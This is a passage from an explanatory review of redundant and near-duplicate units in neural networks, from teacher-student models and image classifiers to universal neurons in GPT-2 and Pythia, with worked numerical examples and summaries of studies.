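Sebastian Goldt, Madhu Advani and colleagues compared the two situations in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks...* (2019). When they trained only the incoming weights, the final error increased with the number of student units, because noise in the training targets kept disturbing the spare units and each one added a little error. When they trained both layers, the error stayed constant or fell as the student became wider. With S-shaped activation functions, several student units could share each teacher unit, and their random errors partly averaged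 out.

As with dropout, when m students share a contribution equally and make independent errors, the variance of the error falls by a factor of m. The benefit disappears if they all make the same error.

### Nearly equal units that are not redundant

Units can also approach the same incoming weights without becoming redundant. Martinelli and colleagues found long, nearly flat channels in the loss, in which the incoming vectors of two units converge while their outgoing weights grow without limit, with opposite signs. The loss keeps falling along these channels, but so slowly that they are easy to mistake for ordinary minima.

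The outgoing weights 50.5 and −49.5 from the first section illustrate what such units compute. If the two units have identical incoming weights, they act like one unit with outgoing weight 1. Suppose instead that their incoming weight vectors are w + 0.01u and w − 0.01u, where u has length 1, and that the activation function is softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of ReLU. For an input x with w·x = 0 and u·x = 2, the weighted sums are 0.02 and −0.02, and the pair contributes 1.69. A single unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight 1 would contribute only 0.69.

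The difference comes from the slope of the activation function. With z = w·x and s = u·x,

50 [σ(z + 0.01s) − σ(z − 0.01s)] ≈ s σ′(z)

As the incoming vectors converge, the pair's contribution approaches σ(z) + s σ′(z). The second term is a gated linear unit, where s is a linear function of the input and σ′(z) controls how much of it passes through. No single softplus unit can compute this, so merging the pair because its incoming vectors have a cosine similarity near 1 would damage the network.

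Outgoing weights distinguish near-copies from channel pairs. Units within each cluster that Chen and colleagues found in image classifiers had similar outgoing weights, so they are near-copies.

Martinelli and colleagues found that training from standard random weights reached channels on every data set they tried, and more often when the target function was rougher. Channels appeared in every layer of networks with three hidden layers, and some involved more than two units. The final losses were about the same as at ordinary minima. In practice, training stops partway along a channel. As the distance 2ε between the incoming vectors shrinks, the steepest curvature of the loss grows as 1/ε², until steps of a fixed size overshoot. Weight decay also halts progress, because it penalises the growing outgoing weights. All these networks were small, and it is not known how often channels form in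 large models.

### How scale decides which units keep a job

Units that start with the same function can diverge during training. Rescaling a ReLU unit's incoming weight vector w and outgoing weight a leaves its contribution unchanged if the direction of w and the product q = a‖w‖ stay the same, but Wang (2026) showed in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* that it affects how the unit learns.

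Wang trained eight student units on a teacher with one unit. All eight started with the same direction and with q = 1/8. Only their imbalance, a² − ‖w‖², varied. Without weight decay, gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps each unit's imbalance constant. For imbalances of 32 and −32, the starting values are:

| Imbalance | Outgoing weight | Length of incoming vector | q | a/‖w‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
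| 32 | 5.66 | 0.022 | 0.125 | 256 |
| −32 | 0.022 | 5.66 | 0.125 | 0.0039 |

Each unit's q changes at a rate proportional to a² + ‖w‖², which is the same in both rows. Its direction turns at a rate proportional to a/‖w‖, so the first unit starts turning about 65,000 times faster than the second, although both compute the same function.

If all eight units have the same imbalance, they are exact copies and remain so. They turn towards the teacher together, and each ends with one eighth of its contribution. If instead one unit has an imbalance of 32 and the other seven have −32, the first unit turns quickly to the teacher's direction and its q rises to 1. The other seven are still pointing in nearly their original direction, where their output only adds error, so training reduces their contributions to zero.

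Wang proved that the slow units never reach the teacher's direction, so they never take back a share. Once the first unit fits the teacher, the residuals shrink exponentially, and so does the force that turns the slow units. They can turn only by a further angle of at most order 1/D², where D is the size of the imbalance. Their outgoing weights go to zero, while their incoming vectors keep a length of about √D. The two finished networks compute the same function, but one contains eight copies and the other contains one working unit and seven that can be deleted.

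The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, unlimited data, a starting direction within 60° of the teacher's and a sufficiently large imbalance. The result also holds for gradient descent with small enough steps. In another experiment, eight students with different starting directions learned from a teacher with two units. In all 20 random starts, moving the positive imbalances from students 1 and 4 to students 2 and 3 changed which students learned the two teacher units. But when both students with positive imbalances started nearer the same teacher unit, other students sometimes kept part of the second one.

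Such large differences in imbalance are unlikely in ordinary training. With the LeCun scheme, for instance, every unit in a wide first layer with many inputs starts with an incoming vector of length about 1 and a small outgoing weight, so all the imbalances are close to −1. Weight decay also reduces the imbalances over time. Wang's experiment is better read as proof that a network's starting function does not determine how many copies it ends up with.

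### Why not train a narrow network from the start?

The main argument for training forty units that end up doing the work of four is that narrow networks get stuck more often. In the 2021 experiments by Şimşek and colleagues, student networks with five units matched a four-unit teacher from only some of 50 random starts, while students with 45 units succeeded every time.

They also counted the critical points that splitting creates. If a task needs 30 units and the network has 31, each distinct minimum of a 29-unit network produces about 6.6 families of critical points for every family of perfect solutions. If the network has 300 units instead, families of perfect solutions outnumber families of inferior critical points that come from splitting by at least 25,000 to one, under an assumption about how many critical points the narrower networks have. These counts agree with the experiment,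 but they don't measure how likely training is to reach each family.

Splitting a unit can also turn a minimum into a saddle. Zhang and colleagues took a two-unit network at a minimum and split one unit equally into two and then into three. The number of directions in which the loss curved downwards rose from none to one to two. In a network trained on the Iris data set of flower measurements, the number rose from three to five to seven. A wider network therefore has more ways to leave a point where the narrow network would stop or slow down during training.

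Sareen and colleagues give another reason, which is that copies can speed up training. Gradient descent is slow when the loss curves steeply in some directions and gently in others, because the steep directions limit the step size. Suppose a unit's incoming weight has curvature 16 and its outgoing weight has curvature 1, with no interaction between them. If four copies replace the unit, each with a quarter of the outgoing weight, moving all four incoming weights together has curvature 16/4 = 4, and moving all four outgoing weights together has curvature 1 × 4 = 4. The ratio between the two curvatures falls from 16 to 1. Sixteen copies would be too many, because the curvatures would become 1 and 16.

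In experiments by Sareen and colleagues, students of a teacher with eight units needed fewer training steps as their width increased from 8 to 64, and the range of curvatures narrowed. Convolutional networks and small Transformers showed similar trends. Sareen and colleagues describe their theory as an existence result, meaning it shows that wide networks have well-shaped minima but not that training must find them. A wider network also does more computation at each step, so taking fewer steps may not reduce the total computation.

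An early experiment shows that redundancy can help and that the benefit is hard to explain. Medler and Dawson (1994), in *Training redundant artificial neural networks*, used the parity problem, in which the output should be 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1. Their standard network had as many hidden units as inputs. Their redundant network had five of these side by side, with different random weights, and a final unit that learned to combine their outputs. The table gives the number of runs, out of ten, that solved each problem within 30,000 passes through the data.

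| Inputs | Standard, S-shaped units | Redundant, S-shaped units | Standard, bell-shaped units | Redundant, bell-shaped units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 7 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

The redundant networks had five times as many hidden units and an additional layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. Changing the activation function also removed most of the failures. On the easiest problem, redundancy didn't save computation. The median was 623 passes instead of 2,599, but each pass ran five networks, so the total was equivalent to about 3,115 passes through one.

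The five networks also remained different from one another. Medler and Dawson examined one redundant network that had solved the three-input problem. Two of its parts gave mostly correct answers, and each was right on the two patterns that the other missed. A third part had learned the opposite answer, which the final unit reversed by giving it a negative weight. The network benefited from these differences between its parts.

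Extra units can also slow training. Weihang Xu and Simon Du proved in 2023 that when the teacher is a single ReLU unit, gradient descent converges exponentially more slowly if the student has more than one unit. Width may therefore help a network avoid getting stuck but delay the last stage of fitting.

Experiments on pruning, which removes parts of a trained network, also have mixed results. As Wang recounts, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin found in 2019 that some small subnetworks train well from their original starting weights but worse from new random ones. In the same year, Zhuang Liu and colleagues removed larger structures, such as whole filters, and trained the remaining network from new random weights. The networks trained this way could match or exceed pruned networks that kept their trained weights and were trained further. In such cases, researchers could have trained the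 narrow network from the start if they had known its shape.

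## Repeated units in image classifiers

Chen and colleagues found large clusters of near-identical units in some layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Similar units are less common in some other image classifiers, but a random subset of the units in a wide layer can hold nearly all the information in the whole layer.

### Filters that point the same way

RoyChowdhury, Sharma and Learned-Miller (2017), in *Reducing Duplicate Filters in Deep Neural Networks*, counted similar units in networks trained on CIFAR-10. They compared the incoming weight vectors in the first layer, linked any two with a cosine similarity above 0.9, and counted each set of connected units as one group. Wide layers had far fewer groups than units in fully connected networks, where every unit reads the whole image:

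| Units in the layer | Groups without dropout | Groups with 50% dropout | Groups with 80% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 95 | 97 |
| 500 | 277 | 290 | 285 |
| 1,000 | 356 | 368 | 384 |

Doubling the width from 500 to 1,000 units added only 79 groups. Each vector has 3,072 entries, so a cosine of 0.9 between two vectors is not a coincidence. However, two vectors in the same group can have a cosine below this threshold. Three vectors at 0°, 25° and 50° form one group because neighbouring vectors have a cosine of 0.91, but the cosine between the outer two is only 0.64. Vectors in the same group also differed widely in length, and the comparison left out the biases, so the units are at best nearly parallel rather than nearly exact copies.

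Dropout slightly increased the number of groups in most of these networks. In the small tanh networks of Zhang and Xu, it instead gathered the units into a few directions, so its effect evidently depends on the network and the task.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues also followed the 500-unit layer through training. Its vectors started out almost perpendicular. Blocks of similar vectors appeared at the first sharp drop in the loss, between batches 190 and 270, and then gradually became more distinct. Networks that start from small weights go through a similar sequence, forming a few groups at first and more later.

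In a small convolutional network, near-duplicate filters were uncommon in the first layer and absent from later ones. RoyChowdhury and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks rarely develop near-duplicates because these networks have fewer weights. The clusters in VGG-16 show that this is not a general rule, though that network was much deeper.

The similarity among filters can also vary between the layers of one network. Xu and colleagues examined a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared the weights of the filters in its first and last convolutional layers, and the filters' outputs on 512 images. Both the weights and the outputs formed clear groups in the last layer, but much weaker ones in the first. Width is one possible reason, since the last layer has 512 filters and the first has 64. They compared only these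 two layers of one network, using maps of cosine similarity, and did not count the groups.

Xu and colleagues also trained a network with a single convolutional layer on MNIST, starting from very small weights. After training, the filters' outputs were more alike than their weights, which can happen when neighbouring pixels have similar brightness.

### Removable and replaceable units in wider networks

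Casper and colleagues measured how two of the looser kinds of redundancy from the first section, prunable units and linearly redundant units, grow with width. The two counts came from different tests:

- For prunable units, they switched off random units in a trained network and estimated how many could go before 20% of the test images received a different label.
- For redundant units, they subtracted the layer's effective rank, at 95% of the variance, from its number of units.

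They trained ResNet-18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, AlexNet and ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, and small fully connected networks on synthetic data. They varied the widths from a quarter of the standard size to four times it. Inception-v3 was too large to widen as a whole, so they widened only one of its layers beyond the standard size.

The table shows the average factor by which each count grew when the network's width doubled. A factor of 2 means the count grew only in proportion to the width, which is what Casper and colleagues expect of networks with random, untrained weights.

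| Networks compared | Growth in prunable units | Growth in redundant units |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet networks | 3.15 to 3.86 | 1.79 to 2.20 |
| CIFAR-10 networks, true and random labels | 1.97 to 2.69 | 2.21 to 2.59 |
| AlexNet with three starting schemes | 2.29 to 2.81 | 2.25 to 2.42 |
| Small networks on synthetic data | 2.03 to 2.14 | 2.08 to 2.45 |

Most factors are above 2, so the share of redundant units usually rises with width. The number of non-redundant units rises too. If 10 of a layer's 100 units are redundant and the factor is 2.4, doubling the layer to 200 units gives 24 redundant units and 176 non-redundant ones, up from 90. Most of the added units therefore still contribute something new.

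The starting weights influenced which kind of redundancy developed. Casper and colleagues trained AlexNets without explicit regularisation, using either Xavier initialisation (which they call Glorot) or He initialisation, which gives the starting weights a higher variance. With Xavier, wider networks tolerated the random removal of many more units, while the correlations between units rose only slightly. With He, tolerance increased less and correlations increased more. Accuracy did not fall as the networks got wider in either case. Replacing normally distributed starting weights with uniformly distributed ones made little difference, which suggests that the variance was the important factor.

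This result need not contradict early alignment, which might be expected to make units more similar when starting weights are smaller. Both schemes use starting weights far larger than the tiny ones that cause strong alignment, and units' activations can be correlated even when their weights are not parallel.

Redundancy also grew with width in networks that had learned no useful rule. Casper and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. All the networks of standard width or more fitted at least 99% of these labels, and their number of redundant units still more than doubled with each doubling of width. Data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), dropout and weight decay had only modest effects on the growth of either count.

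The two counts aren't directly comparable in convolutional layers. The removal test switched off single positions in a filter's output, while the variance test treated the whole filter as one unit. A filter that loses some positions still works at the others, so a high count of prunable units doesn't mean the layer has many prunable filters.

### Groups with equivalent information

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, looked for repetition between groups of units instead of single ones. They trained wide classifiers with weight decay and studied the last hidden layer, from which the output layer computes the class. Their main test works as follows:

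1. Choose a random subset of the units in this layer and set the activations of all the others to zero. Leave every remaining weight as it is.
2. Measure the error on test images, and repeat with 500 random subsets of each size.
3. Subtract the error of an ensemble that combines 20 separately trained networks of the greatest width. This estimates the error that would remain however wide the network became.
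4. See how the remaining excess error depends on the size of the subset.

Above a critical subset size, the excess error fell roughly as the inverse square root of the number of units. For example, an excess of 2 percentage points with 200 units would fall to 1 point with 800. Below the critical size, the error fell faster, because each added unit still supplied missing information. Large enough subsets did about as well as full networks trained at the same width.

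| Task | Width of the layer | Critical size | Width divided by critical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even digit | 512 | about 50 | about 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | about 100 | about 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | about 200 | about 5 |

The MNIST network was fully connected, and the other two were Wide ResNet-28s, which are wide convolutional networks with residual connections. The critical sizes are approximate. In their appendix, Doimo and colleagues put the two CIFAR values at 64 and 128, which would mean about eight groups in each layer instead of five.

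Large subsets of units also contained the same information as the whole layer. With only a subset above the critical size, the network still classified almost all the training images correctly. A linear formula could reconstruct the whole layer's activations from such a subset almost perfectly, and the small remaining errors were practically uncorrelated between units.

Doimo and colleagues call these subsets clones, but a unit in one clone need not match any unit in another. Suppose that two independent features p and q vary by the same amount, and a layer has four units with activations p, q, p + q and p − q. The first two units contain all the information, and so do the last two, because half their sum is p and half their difference is q. Yet the correlation between a unit in one pair and a unit in the other is only 0.71 in absolute value. The pairs aren't fixed clusters, since p and q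 can be recovered from any two of the four units. Comparing units two at a time would find no duplicates, although the layer holds its information twice.

A random subset must be much larger than the number of independent quantities in the layer. Doimo and colleagues estimated the layer's intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate an input among the layer's activations. It was 2 for MNIST, 12 for CIFAR-10 and 14 for CIFAR-100, well below the critical sizes. The intrinsic dimension is only a lower limit on the size of a clone.

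### Why repeated information can reduce error

Averaging n groups divides the error variance by n if their errors are independent, as with the student units that shared a teacher unit. If each group's error has variance 1 and every two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

| Number of groups | Variance with independent errors | Variance with ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
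| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the variance cannot fall below 0.2, however many groups there are. Redundancy is therefore useful when groups agree on the features but differ in their noise.

The typical size of an error is the square root of its variance, so it falls as 1/√n when the errors are independent. Doimo and colleagues interpret the inverse-square-root decay of the test error as a result of this averaging. But the calculation applies to errors in a numerical output, and the share of misclassified images need not fall at the same rate. Doimo and colleagues also note that Geiger and colleagues found the error fell as 1/width in networks without weight decay. The near-perfect reconstruction is therefore stronger evidence of equivalent groups than the rate at which the error falls.

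### When equivalent groups fail to form

Doimo and colleagues trained the same Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay, and the groups did not appear in the run without it. In that run, the error of random subsets no longer followed the inverse-square-root law, and the reconstruction errors stayed strongly correlated throughout training. A DenseNet, another convolutional design, behaved the same way. This fits the finding that weight decay keeps units moving after a network has fitted its examples, but the experiment doesn't identify the mechanism.

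Casper and colleagues saw only modest effects from weight decay, but their test for redundancy is easier to pass. A layer counts as redundant if a few directions explain 95% of its variance, even if the network needs details in the remaining 5% to classify its training images.

The network must also fit its training data completely. In the CIFAR-10 run with weight decay, the correlations between reconstruction errors fell gradually until epoch 160, when the whole network reached zero training error. Over the next 20 epochs, random subsets of 128 and 256 units also reached zero training error, and test error improved slightly. On CIFAR-100, test error fell from 19.4% to 17.65% between epochs 150 and 185, although the network already misclassified fewer than 0.1% of its training images. Accuracy improved as the groups formed, but the learning rate was also falling, so the timing doesn't prove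 that one caused the other.

ResNet-50 networks were trained on ImageNet at widths from a quarter to four times the standard size. The widest had 8,192 units in its last hidden layer and still misclassified about 8% of its training images. Random subsets of this layer did not behave like independent estimates, and even 4,096 units were not enough to reconstruct all the relevant variation in the rest.

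Xu and colleagues found groups of similar filters in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, which was also trained on ImageNet. The two results are compatible because a layer can hold several versions of common features but only one version of rare ones, so it can contain similar units without a second complete set.

The redundancy that Doimo and colleagues found in the last layer depended on the capacity of the whole network, not just on the width of that layer. When they widened only the last layer of a narrow ResNet on CIFAR-10, the test error barely changed. In a DenseNet, they kept the last layer at 128 units and widened the earlier layers. Random subsets of 16 last-layer units could then fit the training set and explained 91% of the variance in the layer.

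### Diffused redundancy

Researchers often reuse a network trained on ImageNet for another task. They keep its weights fixed and train only a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the activations of its last hidden layer. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) asked how many of that layer's units a probe needs. They analysed 30 pre-trained networks and found that many different random subsets of units worked almost as well as the full layer. They call this diffused redundancy because the repeated information is spread throughout the layer.

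In a ResNet-50, a probe on a random 20% of the 2,048 units came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The next table shows how many units could be discarded under a looser standard, which was to keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy. Flowers is a data set with 102 kinds of flower, and ViT-S/16 is a small Vision Transformer, which applies the Transformer architecture to patches of an image.

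| Network | Units in the layer | Discarded for CIFAR-10 | Left | Discarded for Flowers | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 384 | 70% | 115 | 50% | 192 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 80% | 102 | 50% | 256 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 90% | 205 | 20% | 1,638 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 2,048 | 95% | 102 | 50% | 1,024 |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 95% | 205 | 80% | 819 |

The percentages are rough because Nanda and colleagues tested a limited number of subset sizes, with five random choices of each. Still, the number of units left for CIFAR-10 varies only from 102 to 205, although the widest layer is more than ten times as wide as the narrowest. The number needed seems to depend more on the task than on the layer's width. The Flowers task needs more units, perhaps because it has more classes.

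In the ResNet-50, a probe on k random units did about as well as a probe on the k largest principal components once k exceeded about 20% of the units. A random subset that large apparently captures most of the variation that k numbers can capture, which helps explain why random choices work. Two random subsets containing 20% of the units were also similar overall, scoring about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same images.

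Redundancy fell when Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with narrower final layers. With eight units in the layer, a probe needed about 90% of them. Adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to mislead the network, increased redundancy, as did training on a larger version of ImageNet. Dropout at rates from 10% to 80% and a penalty on correlations between units made almost no difference. Nanda and colleagues suggest that redundancy of this kind may be inevitable in wide final layers, although they tried only one strength of the correlation penalty.

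These results are compatible with the failure to find equivalent groups in ImageNet networks. Nanda and colleagues trained a new classifier for each subset and accepted a 10% loss on tasks with far fewer classes. Doimo and colleagues left the output weights unchanged and required subsets to separate all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A layer can contain many copies of the features that distinguish aeroplanes from frogs but only one set of the features that separate similar dog breeds.

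The small average loss can also hide large losses for particular classes. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time on each of ten equally common classes. Its average accuracy falls to 81% if every class drops to 81%, or if one class drops to zero and the other nine stay at 90%. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is 0 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Nanda and colleagues found that the coefficient rose on all four data sets as they discarded units, so a few classes accounted for most of the loss. A ResNet-50 trained to work well with only its first few units sometimes had even more unequal class accuracies at the same overall accuracy.

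### Newer vision models

Studies of newer vision models from 2025 and 2026 mostly test how much of a network researchers can simplify or remove, not how many units match. The most detailed study is of ConvNeXt V2, a family of convolutional networks with as many as 50,000 small spatial filters. These filters are in depthwise layers, where each filter reads only one channel (the output map of one unit in the previous layer) and a separate step then mixes the channels.

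Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, found that these filters mostly follow a few patterns. They generated 50 candidate patterns from trained filters and repeatedly discarded the one whose removal hurt accuracy least. After a second search among close variants, eight patterns remained. They then replaced every trained filter with the closest match they could get by multiplying one of these patterns by one number and adding another.

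| Model | Spatial filters | Original ImageNet accuracy | With eight patterns | With eight random filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 76.7% | 0.10% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 82.8% | 0.09% |

The networks were not retrained after the replacement. Networks trained with the eight patterns fixed from the start exceeded 80% accuracy.

Units that share a filter pattern are still distinct because they filter different channels. One may blur a channel that responds to fur while another applies the same blur to a channel that responds to sky. Their outputs differ, so merging the two units would discard information. The eight patterns show that the spatial filters have little variety, but the network can still have more than eight distinct units.

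Vision Transformers appear to contain removable units. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes an experiment that kept up to 50 of the most influential units in each layer and randomly switched off 10% to 100% of the others. Classification stayed robust even with a large share of the others off, and keeping the top five units per layer worked best. Some of the units switched off may have duplicated others, but some may have contributed nothing or made classification worse. Residual connections also carry information past each layer, so a layer can lose many units without blocking the signal.

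Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Parameter Reduction Improves Vision Transformers*, removed 32.7% of the weights in a Vision Transformer by making neighbouring blocks share the weights of their feed-forward layers. The resulting model reached 81.47% accuracy on ImageNet. This suggests that the standard design has more separate weights than the task requires, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces duplicates.

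Similar meanings are also weak evidence of duplication. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces a redundancy score based on the concepts that units represent. The score is calculated by taking the highest cosine similarity between each unit's concept vector and that of any other unit, then averaging these values across units. The paper warns that the stripes of a zebra and those of a striped fish may score as similar, even though a model that recognises both animals needs to tell them apart.

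Some redundancy is found in combinations of units rather than in single units. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) examines models trained to match images with captions. Removing certain noise directions from their image representations left ImageNet accuracy unchanged, while removing the same number of random directions usually reduced it, most of all in one large CLIP model. If two units always have equal activations, for example, the direction that measures their difference carries no information, so removing it has no effect. But a removable direction can also combine small amounts of hundreds of units, none of which can be removed alone without effect.

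## Near-duplicate neurons in language models

Small language models contain groups of neurons that respond to the same word or letter, although their weights mostly differ. The most detailed evidence comes from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. Wes Gurnee and colleagues were looking for neurons that recur in separately trained models, but they also found near-duplicates within single models and proposed five explanations for them.

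### Matching neurons across training runs

Gurnee and colleagues studied three small Transformers, each trained five times from different random starting weights. They recorded the activations of all the feed-forward neurons on 100 million tokens (words or fragments of words). Their matching procedure works as follows:

1. Correlate one neuron's activations with those of every neuron in a second run of the same model, and keep the highest value.
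2. Repeat this after replacing the neurons in each layer of the second run with random mixtures of them. The highest value is now a baseline.
3. Subtract the baseline from the first value, and average the difference over the four other runs.

A neuron counted as universal if its average best match exceeded its average baseline by more than 0.5. For example, a neuron with an average best match of 0.8 and an average baseline of 0.25 scores 0.55 and qualifies. The baseline is needed because a wide layer contains something that correlates with almost any signal.

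| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Dropout rate | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 0.1 | 4.16% |
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 0.1 | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 0 | 1.26% |

The paper also reports 1,253 universal neurons for GPT-2 medium, which works out at 1.27%. Because the score is an average, a neuron could qualify despite a poor match in one run, but the matches were fairly even. For universal neurons in GPT-2 medium, the correlation in the best-matching run was on average only 0.105 higher than in the worst.

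These percentages depend heavily on the threshold. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, examined five runs of GPT-2 small three quarters of the way through training, using 5 million tokens. They found 11.33% of neurons universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% at 0.5 and 2.41% at 0.6.

A match between neurons in two models is also weak evidence of duplicates within either model. If two neurons in one model each have a correlation of 0.8 with the same neuron in another, their correlation with each other can be as low as 0.8² − (1 − 0.8²) = 0.28. If both correlations are 0.9, the minimum is 0.62.

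### Near-duplicates inside one model

Gurnee and colleagues found the near-duplicates when they examined what the universal neurons respond to. The most common kind in GPT-2 medium responds to one particular word or part of a word, and is found mostly in the first two layers. Often several neurons in the same model responded to the same word. Universal neurons existed for 18 of the 26 letters, and some letters had several. In later layers, groups of neurons raised or lowered the predicted probability of the same set of tokens, such as years.

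The largest group had 105 neurons, all of which respond to the marker that opens a sequence of text. They were counted together because they share this trigger, but some may respond differently to the rest of the text. The correlations excluded the opening marker, so the neurons' shared response to it cannot explain why they matched across runs.

To look for literal duplicates, the researchers used cosine similarity to find each neuron's closest counterpart, comparing incoming and outgoing weights separately. This test can detect parallel units as well as exact copies. Very few neurons in any of the three models had a literal duplicate. However, universal neurons had closer counterparts than other neurons, and GPT-2 small, which had the largest share of universal neurons, also had the most similar weights.

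### Five explanations

It seems wasteful for a model to use two neurons for one job when a single neuron with doubled outgoing weights could do it. Gurnee and colleagues listed five possible reasons:

- Weight decay rewards the model for spreading a computation over several neurons.
- Dropout rewards spare copies.
- Some of the neurons are leftovers that were useful earlier in training and then got stuck.
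- The neurons agree on common features of text but respond to different rare ones.
- Each neuron computes the same feature with an independent error, so the group is more accurate than any member.

Weight decay does not explain the results of the weight comparison well. It favours ReLU units that point the same way, but the penalty is the same however those units divide their output. This is only approximately true for the GELU units in these models, so splitting a job between neurons might sometimes reduce the penalty. But the resulting neurons would have the same incoming and outgoing directions, and the comparison rarely found such neurons.

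Comparing the neurons' weights can't rule out dropout as an explanation, because dropout acts on the neurons' contributions and can equalise those while the weights still differ. The stronger objection is that the GPT-2 models apply dropout after the outgoing weights, to the entries of the layer's combined output vector. Switching off one entry removes that part of every neuron's contribution at once, so ten copies sharing a job lose exactly as much as one neuron doing it alone. Spare copies would help if dropout switched off some neurons and left others on. Pythia-160M was also trained without dropout, yet its share of universal neurons was about the same as GPT-2 medium's.

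The leftover explanation makes no clear prediction about weights either, but it does predict that some of the neurons no longer matter. Universal neurons tend to have large weights for their layer, which is hard to explain if they are idle, since weight decay shrinks the weights of any neuron that no longer helps the model fit the data. Nandan and colleagues also found that the share of neurons that were universal rose slightly during training, from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and that more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. Switching off the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, most of all in the first layer.

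They report that switching off all the other neurons, about 94% of the total, had little effect. That is surprising, and the experiment would be worth repeating. Even if the result holds, switching off a whole group shows only that the group matters, so a few idle duplicates could be hidden among the useful neurons.

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) matched neurons between two runs of Pythia at several stages of training, pairing two neurons only if each was the other's best match. In the 410-million-parameter model, the number of pairs fell from 9,770 after 1,000 steps to 3,787 after 10,000, and then settled at about 5,200. Many early matches therefore disappeared, so neurons can evidently change a good deal after early training. The counts don't follow individual neurons, though, so we can't tell from them whether some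 duplicates remained from early training.

Gurnee and colleagues favour the last two explanations because they fit the weights best. Rare features would make the weights differ without much effect on the correlation of activations. There is also some direct evidence, as neurons for the same word sometimes responded differently depending on whether the word stood alone, began a longer word or appeared inside one.

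Error averaging is most plausible for neurons that affect predictions. GPT-2 medium has many neurons that promote year tokens and many that suppress them. The suppressing neurons were active far more often when the next token was a year, which suggests that they adjust the model's confidence when a year is likely but not certain. Averaging several imperfect estimates of that likelihood could give a better one. The benefit is less obvious for neurons that recognise the current word, because the model receives that word as input, although interference from other features could still cause errors. The researchers did not measure whether the errors of near-duplicates are independent.

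Neurons can also do the same job with different weights when no rare features or errors are involved. A neuron that detects one word needs a positive weighted sum on that word and a negative one on everything else, and many incoming weight vectors can satisfy this. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) notes that the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet both have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (1, 1). Two neurons can therefore detect the same feature through unrelated weights. Neurons in the first and second layers may also need different weights for the same job, because the first layer changes the second layer's input. The weight comparison is strong evidence against literal copies, but weaker evidence for any particular alternative.

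### Two neurons that agree on a frequent word

A small example shows how two highly correlated neurons can respond to different rare features. Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens. Neurons A and B both have activation 4 on a frequent word that occurs 500 times. A also has activation 4 on one rare word, and B on another, each occurring five times. Both neurons are inactive on all other tokens and have an outgoing weight of 1.

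| Token | Occurrences | A | B | Joint output | After deleting A | After deleting A and doubling B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| frequent word | 500 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| A's rare word | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B's rare word | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| all others | 9,490 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between A and B is 0.99. They agree on 9,990 of the 10,000 tokens, and the ten disagreements hardly affect a measure that weights every token equally.

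The weights of A and B are much less alike than their activations. Suppose that the words have perpendicular input vectors of length 1. Each neuron's incoming weight vector is then 4 times the sum of the vectors for the frequent word and its own rare word, so the cosine similarity between the two weight vectors is only 0.5. If each neuron responded to nine rare words of its own instead of one, the cosine similarity would drop to 0.1, while the correlation between their activations would still be 0.91.

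Ablation (switching off a neuron to see what changes) can distinguish the two if the test includes the rare words. Deleting A removes all output on A's rare word and doesn't change the output on B's. Doubling B's outgoing weight to compensate restores the output on the frequent word exactly, but A's rare word still has no output and B's has twice as much as it should. The squared error of this merger, averaged over the whole text, is 0.016, about 0.5% of the output's mean square of 3.2, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that A and B were duplicates.

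The same approach could help decide between the last two explanations in a real model. Researchers could collect the tokens on which two near-duplicates disagree most and switch off each neuron on those tokens. If the neurons differ on rare features, the disagreements should cluster around particular words or contexts, and each neuron should matter in its own contexts. If they average out errors, the disagreements should look irregular. Later layers can compensate for a missing neuron, so a small effect would be harder to interpret than a large one.

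### Earlier results on BERT and XLNet

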